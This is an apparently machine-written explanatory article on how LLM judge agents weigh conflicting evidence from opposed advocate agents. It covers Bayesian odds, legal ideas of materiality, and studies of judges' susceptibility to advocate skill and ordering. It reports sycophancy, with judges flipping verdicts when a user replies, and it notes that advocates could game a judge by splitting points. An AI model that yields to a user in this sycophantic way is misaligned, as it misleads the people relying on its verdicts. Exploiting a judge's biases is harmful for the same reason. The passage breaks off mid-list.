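# How LLM judge agents weigh conflicting evidence from opposed analyses

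## What a judge agent receives and what it must return

A judge agent is a program, built on a large language model (LLM), that reads analyses written for opposite sides of a question and returns one verdict. An LLM is trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, and it becomes an agent when a developer gives it a role, instructions and often tools such as a search engine. Developers use judge agents when the evidence on a question conflicts, such as whether to buy a share, whether a medical claim is true or whether a contract clause covers a case. They hope that two agents, each told to make the best case for one side, will present evidence that a single agent would leave out. The judge must then weigh that evidence, and it can do this badly.

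### From shared material to verdict

The process usually starts with a shared file of documents, data or reports that other agents have prepared. If both sides work from the same file, their disagreement comes more from how they interpret the evidence than from what each side found. The system then assigns two advocates opposing sides. Each argues its side regardless of what it would otherwise conclude, so the mere fact that it argues for a claim is not evidence for that claim. The advocates read each other's cases and reply, for one or more rounds.

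The judge receives the question, the two analyses and the rebuttals. It should also receive the shared file, because without it the judge cannot check a quotation or notice a fact that both sides left out.

The judge must return a verdict, a probability and reasons. The verdict determines what to do. The probability records how strongly the evidence favours the claim, and can be used to score the judge once the answer is known. The reasons should list the evidence items and the weight of each. An evidence item is a checkable statement of fact, kept separate from the arguments built on it. Published systems tend to return only part of this output.

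### Three published designs

*TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a system modelled on a trading firm. Four kinds of analyst agent write reports on a company, covering its accounts, the mood on social media, the news and the price charts. Drawing on those reports, a bull researcher argues for buying and a bear researcher argues against it, in a debate held in ordinary language. A facilitator agent sets the number of rounds, reads the debate, "selects the prevailing perspective" and records it for a trader agent, which decides whether to buy, sell or hold. The facilitator acts as the judge and must choose a side, but it doesn't have to give a probability or say how much weight each report received.

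In a simulation over the first three months of 2024, the framework returned between 23% and 27% on Apple, Google and Amazon shares, more than buy-and-hold and the rule-based strategies that Xiao and colleagues tested alongside it. They did not report results for the framework without the debate, so the returns are poor evidence of how well the facilitator weighs conflicting evidence. Three months is also a short record, and the risk-adjusted returns were higher than Xiao and colleagues had expected. Tauric Research, the organisation behind the code, offers it for research and not as trading advice.

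*Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate with Progressive RAG and Role-Switching for Controversial Claim Verification* (Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues, 2026) describes PROClaim, a system that checks a claim about COVID-19 by treating it as a court case. (RAG is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model uses retrieved documents as it writes.) PROClaim splits the claim into premises that can be tested separately and searches a collection of medical abstracts for each one. It also runs one search worded to find support and another worded to find challenges. Each abstract gets a score between 0 and 1 for relevance and another for credibility, and the system multiplies the two. It admits abstracts whose product is above 0.5, marks those between 0.1 and 0.5 as disputed, and discards the rest.

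In PROClaim, a plaintiff agent argues for the claim and a defense agent argues against it for up to ten rounds, and both can request new searches when gaps appear. They then swap sides and argue the whole case again, to test whether their arguments depend on the evidence or only on the side they were assigned. Three judges, each running on a different model, read the full record and vote "supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive", and the majority decides the verdict. On a set of COVID-19 claims with known answers, PROClaim was right 81.7% of the time, ten percentage points better than an ordinary debate between agents.

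PROClaim returns a number with its verdict. The base of the number is 0.8 times the share of judges who voted for the winning verdict, plus 0.3 times the average mark, from 0 to 1, that the judges gave to the evidence, the arguments and the sources. Two votes out of three and an average mark of 0.8 give 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.77. The system then adjusts this for the side-swapping test and for the winning side's criticism of its own case. Most of the number therefore comes from agreement among the judges. Chowdhury and colleagues found agreement to be the best predictor of accuracy, but when they switched off the searches during the debate, the judges agreed more and accuracy fell by 7.5 points. They also score "inconclusive" as "supported", on the courtroom principle that a claim stands until someone refutes it, but somebody about to spend money on the claim would want to know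 which of the two answers the judges gave.

The third design, from *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), has no advocate agents. The study ran five language models on live markets with simulated money. In one configuration, a manager agent consults specialists in trading, news, calculation and criticism. When their findings conflict, the manager can call an analyst agent, whose prompt tells it to synthesise the evidence and "make conflicts explicit". The analyst fills in a fixed form with fields for a summary, points of consensus, points of conflict, hidden risks, a recommended resolution and a confidence figure.

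This is better than naming only a winner, because a reader can see which conflicts the resolution had to settle. But the form has no field for how much weight each item received, and it doesn't specify whether the confidence is in the resolution, the trade or the summary. The manager's form comes a little closer to recording weight, because it requires the evidence supporting the decision, the evidence opposing it and the reason for rejecting the alternative. Zhao and colleagues also measured how far the manager's final decisions drew on the specialists' evidence, and the scores ranged from 0.52 for GPT-5.4 to 0.98 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A high score means that the evidence reached the decision, but it could still have been given the wrong weight.

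### Who argued better, and what is true

A developer can ask a judge which side argued better or which answer is true, and the two questions can have different answers.

*Structured Adversarial Synthesis* (Sadhu, Patra and Basu, 2025) uses a judge agent to pick the winner of a debate about a company's earnings call. A bull agent and a bear agent argue from the same briefing on the call, and a devil's advocate agent questions both. The judge receives the debate history and must return "Bull" or "Bear" with one sentence of justification. Its prompt tells it to decide on logic and the evidence presented, but it is still assessing how well two agents argue the sides they were assigned. The bull's prompt requires it to frame every data point as a strength or an opportunity, and the bear's prompt requires it to view the same data as cost, threat or risk.

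*Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień, 2026) presents a design called 3-Ply. A plaintiff argues that the answer to a question is yes, a defendant argues no, the plaintiff replies, and a judge answers the question. Under its prompt, the judge must evaluate the question independently before sorting both sides' points into sound and weak ones, and must treat the sides "as positions, not facts". The judge can therefore agree with the side that argued less well.

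On 1,250 yes-or-no questions, most of them legal, 3-Ply showed no significant gain over a single call to the same small model, GPT-5-mini, although it used four calls. Where the two disagreed, 3-Ply was right 47.0% of the time. Wrong "no" answers made up 82% of the single call's mistakes and 66% of 3-Ply's. Steging and colleagues tentatively attribute this difference to the more polarised set-up, but it could also arise because the plaintiff speaks twice and the defendant once. They did not run a version that asked the judge to pick a winner, so they did not test whether the wording of the judge's instructions matters.

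In principle, though, the wording matters a good deal. Suppose an investment has a 45% chance of paying off and is worth making at anything above 40%. A judge asked to name a winner would be correct to answer "Bear", since the bear has the better case, but the investor should still buy. The judge would also answer "Bear" if the chance were 5%, when the investor should not buy. The problem gets worse when the advocates know more than the judge, which is the situation researchers have in mind when they propose debate as a way to oversee advanced AI.

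### Odds, likelihood ratios and scores

To return a probability that follows from the evidence, the judge needs a rule for combining pieces of evidence. Bayes' rule is one such rule and is simplest when written in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability p that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, or p/(1−p), so a probability of 80% gives odds of 4. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability.

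The likelihood ratio of an evidence item is how many times more probable the item is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose 90% of drugs that win approval met the goal of their trial, and 30% of drugs that don't win approval also met theirs. Meeting the goal then has a ratio of 3 for the claim that a drug will win approval. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. An advocate's assigned conclusion has a ratio of 1, because the advocate would have stated it whether or not it was true.

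Bayes' rule in odds form is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the item arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. A claim at 20% has odds of 1/4, and an item with a ratio of 6 raises them to 1.5, which is 60%. The more familiar version of the rule is P(claim | item) = P(item | claim) × P(claim) / P(item). Dividing this equation for the claim by the same equation for its negation gives the odds form and cancels P(item), which is often hard to estimate. A second item multiplies the odds again, provided its ratio is calculated with the first item taken as known.

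Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The log odds of 80% are ln 4, or about 1.39, those of 50% are 0, and those of 20% are about −1.39. Two equally strong pieces of evidence on opposite sides therefore add up to 0.

Calibration and the Brier score measure a judge's record over many questions. A judge is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 70 of every 100 claims it puts at 70% prove true. Chowdhury and colleagues report an expected calibration error of 0.034 for PROClaim, which means that its stated confidence differed from the actual share of correct verdicts by about 3 percentage points on average. A judge can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing true claims from false ones, for example by answering 50% to every claim in a set of which half are true. The Brier score also rewards telling the claims apart. It is the mean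 squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), and lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the claim proves true and 0.49 if it proves false, while a judge that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

### An invented example: will the drug win approval?

This case and its numbers are invented. A firm is considering investing in a drug company, and the judge must assess whether the company's drug will win approval this year. The prior probability is 50%, or odds of 1. The firm invests if the probability exceeds 40%, a sensible threshold if success would earn 1.5 for every 1 at risk. One advocate uses items A1 to A3 to argue for approval, and the other uses B1 and B2 to argue against it. Each ratio in the table assumes the items above it are already known.

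| Item | Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | The trial met its goal | 3 | 3 | 75% |
| A2 | A news report of the same trial | 1 (3 if it stood alone) | 3 | 75% |
| A3 | Management is confident | 1.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| B1 | The factory has unresolved manufacturing defects | 1/8 | 0.41 | 29% |
| B2 | A rival has met a delay | 1/1.2 | 0.34 | 26% |

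A judge could easily give too much weight to item A2, the news report. A judge that had seen only the report would be right to give it a ratio of 3, because it would learn from the report that the trial succeeded. Once the judge has the trial result itself, the report adds nothing, and multiplying by 3 again would count the same evidence twice. Management's confidence adds little because managers tend to sound confident whatever the prospects.

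The final odds are 0.34, a probability of 26%, so the firm should not invest. In log odds, the calculation is 1.099 + 0.095 − 2.079 − 0.182 ≈ −1.07. The result is only as accurate as the ratios, which a real judge would have to estimate.

The advocate for approval states 90%, and the advocate against states 15%. The 90% is roughly what the first advocate's three items would give if the news report counted in full and the defects did not exist.

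A judge that knows only these two figures, or attends mainly to them, may average 90% and 15% to get 52.5%. The firm then invests, although the evidence implies a 26% chance of approval. The result looks fair to both sides, but the judge hasn't assessed how serious the defects are. In some forecasting systems, a supervisor agent would investigate them.

The other common failure is to prefer one side for reasons unrelated to the evidence, such as that its text is more fluent or that it spoke last. If the judge prefers the advocate for approval, it returns something near 90% and the firm invests. If it prefers the other advocate, it returns about 15% and the firm stays out, which happens to be the right decision. Someone who looked only at that decision would see nothing wrong, but the same judge might reverse it if the advocates spoke in the opposite order.

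## What makes a piece of evidence material

The judge in the drug example has five evidence items, but the firm's decision depends on one, the defects at the factory. An item's materiality is how much the verdict, or the decision based on it, would change if the judge lost the item or learned it was false. Lawyers and auditors have argued over this idea for decades, and statisticians and intelligence analysts have similar measures. Some of the differences between their definitions affect what a judge agent should do.

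### Securities law and auditing

In the United States, a company that asks its shareholders to vote must not leave material facts out of the document it sends them. The usual test of which facts are material comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC Industries, and the two companies asked TSC's shareholders to approve the sale of all of TSC's assets to National. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the document had omitted facts about National's control over TSC and about whether the terms were favourable.

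The Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would have considered it important or, put another way, that it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. This test doesn't require proof that the fact would have changed the shareholder's vote. A lower court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court rejected that test because managers who feared lawsuits could respond with "an avalanche of trivial information".

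Under the idea of a total mix, the importance of one fact depends on the others. The document had not mentioned that National's president was chairman of TSC's board, but it had disclosed National's 34% stake and that National's nominees held five of the ten board seats. Given those disclosures, the Court would not rule that the omission was so important that reasonable people could not disagree about it. If the document had also left out the stake and the nominees, the Court would have ruled it misleading without a trial.

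Auditors have to decide whether an error in a company's accounts is material, and many used a rule of thumb that an error below 5% is not. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, accepted this rule as a first step but said it was not enough on its own. A smaller error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts or affects whether the company complies with the terms of a loan. The staff also told auditors to consider errors separately and together.

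The law firm Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test* describes a 2011 case in which the Court rejected a similar shortcut. A drug manufacturer wanted materiality to depend on whether reports of harm showed a statistically significant increase in risk, but the Court kept the total mix test.

### Relevance and strength

Trial lawyers instead ask whether a court should hear an item at all. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 401. Test for Relevant Evidence* (2011), an item is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact more or less probable and that fact is of consequence to the case. The federal committee that drafted the rule avoided the word "material" because it considered the term ambiguous. A comment on the Tennessee Courts' *Rule 401* ties materiality to the words "of consequence", so in this usage an item is material if it bears, even weakly, on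 a fact that matters to the case. The federal committee also described relevance as a relation between an item and something to prove. The factory defects, for example, are relevant to whether the drug will win approval this year but have almost no bearing on whether it works.

The committee set a low standard because few items prove a case alone ("a brick is not a wall"). The Hawaii Legislature's *Rule 401 Commentary* concludes that a court should ask whether the evidence is sufficient only once all of it is in. Likewise, a judge agent should not discard an item just because it doesn't settle the question by itself.

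An item's probative value is how much it proves. The law doesn't quantify it, but the statistician I. J. Good defined an item's weight of evidence as the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. He and Alan Turing had measured this weight in decibans, or ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, while codebreaking during the Second World War. Good thought one deciban was about the smallest change a person could perceive. In the drug example, the trial result is worth 4.8 decibans for approval and the defects are worth 9.0 against. Management's confidence is worth 0.4 and the rival's delay 0.8, so a person might not notice either.

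Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA, used the term diagnosticity for how well a piece of evidence distinguishes between hypotheses. In his method, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, an analyst marks in a table how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis. Evidence that fits all of them equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't help the analyst choose between them.

An advocate has a reason to show only that a piece of evidence fits its own side, so the judge has to check how well it fits the other side too. For example, the advocate for approval can truthfully say that managers would likely be confident if approval were coming. The judge has to ask whether they would be almost as likely to be confident if it were not.

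Strong evidence can still leave a decision unchanged. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025) discusses a murder case, modified from a real one, in which police found a zipper pull tab in the defendant's yard that was consistent with the victim's jacket. By Cuellar's figures, one of which she admits is a guess, the match was 101 times more probable if the tab came from the jacket than if it did not. But there were about 505 million other pull tabs in the state, so the match raised the odds that the tab came from the jacket from about 1 in 505 million to about 1 in 5 million, still far too low to conclude that it did.

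### Removing items from the drug example

The deletion test measures materiality more directly, by removing an item, working out the verdict again and comparing the two verdicts. The table shows the test's results for the drug example, with the firm's threshold at 40%.

| Items removed | Odds | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 26% | Don't invest |
| B1, factory defects | 2.75 | 73% | Invest |
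| B2, rival's delay | 0.41 | 29% | Don't invest |
| A3, management's confidence | 0.31 | 24% | Don't invest |
| A1, trial result | 0.34 | 26% | Don't invest |
| A2, news report of the trial | 0.34 | 26% | Don't invest |
| A1 and A2 | 0.11 | 10% | Don't invest |

Removing the defects moves the probability by 47 percentage points and reverses the decision. Removing only the trial result appears to do nothing, because the news report's ratio then rises from 1 to 3, which exactly offsets the loss. The probability falls to 10% only when both the trial result and the news report are removed.

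A judge that tested items one at a time would therefore rank the trial result last, below management's confidence, although the trial result is the best evidence for approval. To avoid this, the judge must group items by source before ranking them. The trial result and the news report form one group because both are based on the same trial.

Grouping also prevents the opposite mistake of counting related items as if they were independent. Cuellar recounts the case of Sally Clark, a British mother whom prosecutors accused of murder after two of her babies died. An expert put the chance of one unexplained infant death at 1 in 8,500 and squared that figure to get about 1 in 73 million for two. This calculation is valid only if the deaths were independent, but siblings can share a cause of death.

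### Changing the belief and changing the decision

The trial group is the second strongest piece of evidence in the example, and removing it cuts the odds to a third. This doesn't change the decision, because the firm would not invest at either 26% or 10%. To reverse the decision, a change must raise the odds from 0.34 to 0.67 (a probability of 40%), or by a factor of about 1.9. Removing the defects is enough to do this, since it raises the odds by a factor of 8.

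If the stakes change, the ranking can change too. Suppose success would earn 3 for every 1 at risk, so investing makes sense above a 25% probability of success. The firm now invests at 26%. If the judge removes management's confidence, the weakest item for approval, the probability falls to 24% and the firm stays out. This trivial item has become decisive because the probability is so close to the threshold, much as a small accounting error becomes material when it turns a loss into a profit.

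A judge should therefore report both changes. The change in belief (most simply, the change in log odds) is useful whatever the reader's stakes, and it shows which items could matter if new evidence brought the verdict closer to the threshold. The change in decision shows which items matter now to this firm. In the TSC case, the Supreme Court chose not to rely on the change in decision, partly because nobody can establish with certainty how shareholders would have voted. A developer has an easier task because a judge agent can decide the same case again without the item, although doing this reliably with a real model is a separate problem.

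*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses both kinds of change. A language model proposes hypotheses about a dataset and tests them by running code. The system repeatedly asks the model whether a hypothesis is true, before and after showing it the result, and uses the answers to estimate how far the model's belief has moved. It counts the result as surprising only if the belief has also crossed a threshold, typically 50%. Domain experts who assessed the hypotheses were also surprised by about two-thirds of the results the system had counted as surprising.

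A 50% threshold would be wrong for the firm, though it makes sense for asking whether a hypothesis is more likely true than false. A finding that raised the chance of approval from 26% to 45% should make the firm invest, but the system would not count it as material.

Losing an item is also different from finding out that it is false. The trial's ratio of 3 came from comparing success rates of 90% and 30%, which leave failure rates of 10% and 70%. If the judge learned that the trial had missed its goal, the ratio would be 1/7 and the probability of approval would drop below 2%, compared with 10% if the judge had no information about the trial. A judge deciding which facts to check should work out both probabilities.

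### Credibility, vividness, length and number

Credibility is how likely an item is to be true as reported. An item can be credible but not material, like the news report of the trial.

The defects are material, so it is worth investigating whether reports of them are credible. Suppose that 5% of the factories whose drugs win approval have defects like these, compared with 40% of the rest, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1/8. Suppose also that the judge has only an anonymous report of defects, from a source that is right 90% of the time whether or not there are any. The source would report defects in 14% of cases that end in approval (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) and in 42% of the others (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1). The likelihood ratio for the report is therefore 1/3, the probability of approval is 48%, and the firm invests.

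In this situation, the most useful thing the judge can do is have someone inspect the factory. The probability returns to 26% if the inspector confirms the defects and rises to 81% if there are none.

Vivid detail can make a piece of evidence seem more important than it is. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Old Chief v. United States* (1997) concerned a man on trial for possessing a gun after a felony conviction. He offered to admit that he had such a conviction, but the prosecution insisted on showing the jury the court record, which described an assault causing serious injury. The Court held that the record was still relevant, but that a judge should discount the value of evidence when other evidence proves the same point, as the admission did. The details of the assault added only a risk that the jury would convict him for being violent, so the trial court should have excluded the record.

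Advocates can create the same problem for a judge agent by describing a single patient's recovery or a factory's leaking pipes at length. The details may help show that the report is true. Once nobody doubts that, the judge should give the item the same weight as if the advocate had stated it in one dry sentence.

The number of arguments is also a poor guide, because several arguments may rest on the same evidence. In the drug example, the firm would need seven more independent items as strong as management's confidence before it invested, because seven factors of 1.1 multiply to about 1.95. Weak independent items add up, which is why auditors have to consider small errors together. But if the advocate for approval quotes seven managers who have all read the same internal forecast, their statements together are little more evidence than one of them alone.

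### Balanced evidence and scarce evidence

A probability of 50% can mean that the judge has strong evidence on both sides or that it has almost none. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence the weight of an argument. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but in either case it adds to the weight. (Good used "weight" for something else, the strength with which an item favours one side.)

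How much a coin toss changes an estimate of the coin's bias depends on how many tosses came before it. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely at first. After k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2). One head in two tosses gives 50%, and so do twenty heads in forty. If the next toss is heads, the first estimate rises to 60% and the second to about 51%.

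With a yes-or-no claim such as the drug's approval, the difference is less obvious. A judge with no evidence and a judge with two strong items that cancel out are both at 50%, and a new independent item with a ratio of 3 would raise both to 75%. But the first judge's probability could easily move a long way because it hasn't yet seen the trial result or the factory inspection, while the second has already seen the items most likely to change its probability. The firm should treat the two verdicts alike if it must decide today, but if it can wait or pay for more research, it has much more reason to do so in the first case.

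Language models seem bad at keeping track of how much evidence they have. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models evidence about a coin both as an ordered list of 64 outcomes and as a sentence stating the number of heads and the number of tails. The order is irrelevant to the coin's bias, so the two forms are the same evidence. Li and colleagues then showed the models 16 new tosses and measured how far the models' estimates moved.

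To express this as an amount of evidence, they fitted the final estimate as a weighted sum of the old proportion of heads and the new one. If the old proportion has weight a and the new one has weight S, the old evidence is worth 16 × a/S tosses. An observer who used all 64 old tosses correctly would give the old proportion four times the weight of the new one, so the formula would return 64.

Li and colleagues ran six of the models themselves, and in these they compared cases where the list and the summary had led to almost the same estimate. Keynes argued that equal probabilities can rest on unequal evidence, but here the evidence was equal too, so the new tosses should have moved both estimates by the same amount. That happened in only one of the six models. In four, the estimate from the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the estimate from the list, and in the remaining one the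 list's estimate moved 2.5 times as far as the summary's. Across all nine models, 64 tosses counted as between 20 and 53 when given as a list and between 9 and 151 when given as a summary. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, was no closer to 64 than the smallest, with 8 billion.

The form of the new evidence also mattered. Li and colleagues found that stating 16 new tosses as a count, rather than writing them out, moved the estimate about twice as far in several models.

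This matters for a judge agent because the advocates choose the form of the evidence. One advocate may write that 48 of 64 patients improved, and another may go through the patients one by one. Both give the same fact, but rebuttals may change the judge's view much less after one version than after the other. Li and colleagues tested only coin tosses, and it's unclear how large the effect would be with trial reports and contracts.

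Reasoning before answering helped three of the models. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones, and then gave 64 tosses the weight of between 58 and 67 in either form. They used the written total even when they had miscounted, so the judge should write down the amounts of evidence where another program can check them.

### A procedure for the judge

A judge agent can apply all this in four steps.

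1. **Split both analyses into evidence items.** If an advocate writes that the drug will sail through after a triumphant trial, the item is that the trial met its goal. The judge should also record how much evidence lies behind each item, such as the number of patients.

2. **Group the items by source.** The judge should trace each item back to the trial, inspection or person it came from. Comparing the wording is not enough. Agarwal and colleagues merge two hypotheses when a model calls them equivalent in more than 70% of its answers, which works for finding duplicates. But two separate trials can produce identical sentences, and a news report can describe a trial in words that the trial's own report never uses.

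3. **Find the points in dispute.** The advocates may disagree about whether an item is true, how strongly it favours one side or whether it is independent of another item. In the drug example, both may accept that the factory has defects and disagree about how often regulators approve a drug anyway. Items that neither side disputes stay in the calculation. The committee behind the Federal Rules of Evidence made the same choice for trials, and an undisputed fact can be the one that decides the case.

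4. **Rank the groups by their effect on the decision.** The judge removes each group in turn and puts first any group whose removal reverses the decision. It orders the others by how far they move the log odds. It should then try removing several groups together, because weak groups that change nothing alone may reverse the decision between them.

The last step needs a likelihood ratio for each group, and getting good ratios from a language model is difficult. In the drug example, quite large errors wouldn't change the ranking. The factory comes first, with a change of 2.08 in log odds, followed by the trial at 1.10, the rival's delay at 0.18 and management's confidence at 0.10. If the true ratio for the defects were 1/5 instead of 1/8, the probability of approval would be 35% and the firm still wouldn't invest. At 1/4 it would be 41%, and the firm would invest. The judge therefore doesn't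 need a precise ratio for every item, but it needs to know whether the ratio for the defects is 1/4 or 1/8.

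## How advocate skill, order and prior belief sway the verdict

The procedure above assumes a judge's verdict depends only on the evidence items. In practice, a language model's verdict also depends on which model wrote each analysis, which analysis came first, what the judge already believed and how each analysis describes its sources. Some of these effects are large enough to reverse a decision like the drug firm's.

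### The same case with different advocates

A judge has to be open to argument, since otherwise the advocates serve no purpose. But if it always sides with the more skilful advocate, the choice of advocates decides the case. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measures how far this happens.

The study used 15 appeal cases in which the court's own judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. A dissent suggests that competent lawyers could defend either answer. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, for a total of 1,200 arguments across the four models. Twenty language model configurations served as judges, including some that used the same model with different amounts of reasoning. In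 each trial, a judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, from two different advocates, and named the party that should win. The judges weren't told which models had written the arguments.

Chance decided which side each advocate argued, so neither had the better cases on average. If the quality of the advocate made no difference, each would win about half its trials against any other. Suttle and Lillis therefore define a judge's persuadability for a pair of advocates as:

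persuadability = |m1 − m2| / 2n

Here m1 and m2 are the numbers of trials each advocate won, and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the persuadability is (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25. Persuadability ranges from 0 to 0.5 and measures how far the better advocate's win rate exceeds 50%. To get an average for a judge, Suttle and Lillis add the differences in wins for all six pairs of advocates and divide by twice the total number of trials.

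The averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the better advocate in a pair typically won between 58% and 70% of the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to over 90% of trials, depending on the judge. All these results were statistically significant. The averages slightly overstate the effect because the formula counts any chance imbalance as persuasion. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that chose at random would still score about 0.04.

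### Reversing the order

Suttle and Lillis then reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. The order has no legal significance, but reversing it changed 11% to 58% of verdicts, depending on the judge.

According to the results table, seven of the 20 judges significantly favoured one position. Two favoured the party that came first, and five favoured the party that came second. Mistral Small sided with the first party only 35% of the time.

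A judge can also be unstable without favouring either position. GPT-5-nano, on its minimal reasoning setting, changed 58% of its verdicts when the order changed, whereas random verdicts would have changed about half the time. Because it sided with the first party in 51% of trials, a developer who checks only how often the first party wins would miss this instability.

Some verdicts may change for reasons other than order, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suttle and Lillis checked this by having each judge decide the cases repeatedly without any arguments. They concluded that reversing the order added substantially more variation for almost every judge, but their figures don't support this for some of the best judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro, on its smaller reasoning budget, gave its usual answer 89% of the time. Two independent runs could therefore disagree in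 up to 2 × 0.89 × 0.11, or about 20%, of cases, while reversing the order changed only 11% of verdicts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its larger budget, the same calculation gives at most 6%, but reversing the order changed 18% of verdicts, so the order probably did matter. A developer can test for this by running the original order twice as well as reversing it.

### Independent judgment or confusion

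GPT-5-nano on its minimal setting had the lowest average persuadability in the study. A judge can score low because it forms its own view of the case and keeps to it, or because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one and decides more or less at random. Good and bad advocates win about equally often in both cases, so the low score doesn't show that GPT-5-nano was the most independent judge.

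Suttle and Lillis used one-sided trials to distinguish between the two explanations. They asked each judge to decide a case from the facts alone, then gave it the same facts with one argument, written by GPT-5.1, for the opposite conclusion. A judge with its own view should usually keep it, while a judge that can't assess arguments will tend to follow whichever one it reads.

| Judge | Average persuadability | Best advocate's win rate in the most uneven pairing | Verdicts changed by reversing the order | Verdicts changed by one opposing argument |
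|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, larger budget (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 0.11 | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger budget | 0.10 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.11 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, chat version | 0.19 | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Magistral Small | 0.11 | 72% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 63% | 58% | 82% |

Five of these six judges have nearly the same average persuadability but behave very differently. Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.1 mostly kept their own view after reading one opposing argument. Magistral and GPT-5-nano usually gave theirs up, so their low scores with two advocates probably reflect confusion. DeepSeek seems able to recognise the better argument but has little resistance to it.

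The one-sided trials don't show that the large models were right, because a judge that held to a mistaken view of the case would produce the same results. Suttle and Lillis did not assess the quality of the decisions.

In another version of the one-sided trials, the judge's earlier answer stayed in the conversation and a user replied with the opposing argument. This raised the share of changed verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 11% to 55%. Suttle and Lillis attribute the rise to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. GPT-5.1, however, changed its verdict less often in this version. A developer should therefore be careful about letting one advocate reply to a verdict, and should give the judge both sides in a fresh prompt.

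### What the better advocates did better

An advocate can win by finding a point that its opponent missed or by stating the same point more fluently. A judge should reward only the first, so it matters which one explains the results.

In the most direct test, Suttle and Lillis had two copies of the same model argue against each other. One copy had read a summary of the arguments from the real case and the other had read only the facts, so they had different material but the same writing ability. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight combinations of two advocate models and four judges, with win rates from 51% to 68%, but only one of the eight results was significant on its own. Suttle and Lillis calculate that eight wins out of eight would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time. This treats the eight results as independent, but they came from only two advocate models arguing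 the same 15 cases.

They also compared the three jurisdictions. Language models probably know more US law than Irish law, so if judges recognise good legal content, the quality of the advocate should matter more in the US cases. It did in 34 of 40 comparisons. However, each jurisdiction supplied only five cases, so the difference could easily come from those particular cases. The evidence suggests that content had some effect, but it doesn't show how much of a strong advocate's advantage came from it.

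Ratings from two law graduates don't provide a reliable standard for the judge models either. The graduates read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and chose the argument more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.116, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did, but neither put GPT-4o last, although the judge models consistently found it the least persuasive. The judge models may be responding to something that lawyers don't value, but the two graduates agreed too little to show this.

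The number of arguments also affected some judges' verdicts. All four Qwen configurations sided significantly more often with the advocate that made more separate points, in one case 59% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro favored the advocate that made fewer. An advocate that knew the judge's preference could exploit it without changing the evidence, by splitting one point into three or leaving out weak points.

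### What the judge already believed

In the drug example, the judge starts from a probability of 50%. A language model may start from a different probability, because its training data may have included material about the company or similar drugs. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, propose an equation for how a model combines such a prior belief with a new message. They tested it in more than ten million trials on 12 models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families. The questions came from fields such as arithmetic, logic and genetics and had checkable answers. Each message proposed an answer that could be right or wrong.

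The equation is:

log [p(v) / p(y)] = (1 + a) × log [q(v) / q(y)] + φ(v) − φ(y)

- v is the answer that the message proposes, and y is any other answer.
- q(v)/q(y) is the odds of v against y before the model sees the message, and p(v)/p(y) is the odds afterwards.
- 1 + a is the prior weight, or how much of its earlier preference the model keeps.
- φ(v) − φ(y) is the push that the message gives to v. Kawada and Kellis call φ the evidence tilt and set it to 0 for every answer except v, although in their measurements some of the push also reached other answers close to v.

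If a is 0, the equation is Bayes' rule in log odds, and the push is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The push itself has four parts:

φ(v) = ρV + γs + f(c) + ηz

- V is the log odds that the model gives to v being valid when asked to check it separately, and ρ is how far that check influences the final answer.
- s describes the apparent source, such as a user or a software tool, and γ is the weight the model gives to it.
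- f(c) is an adjustment for how well the model can answer the question unaided.
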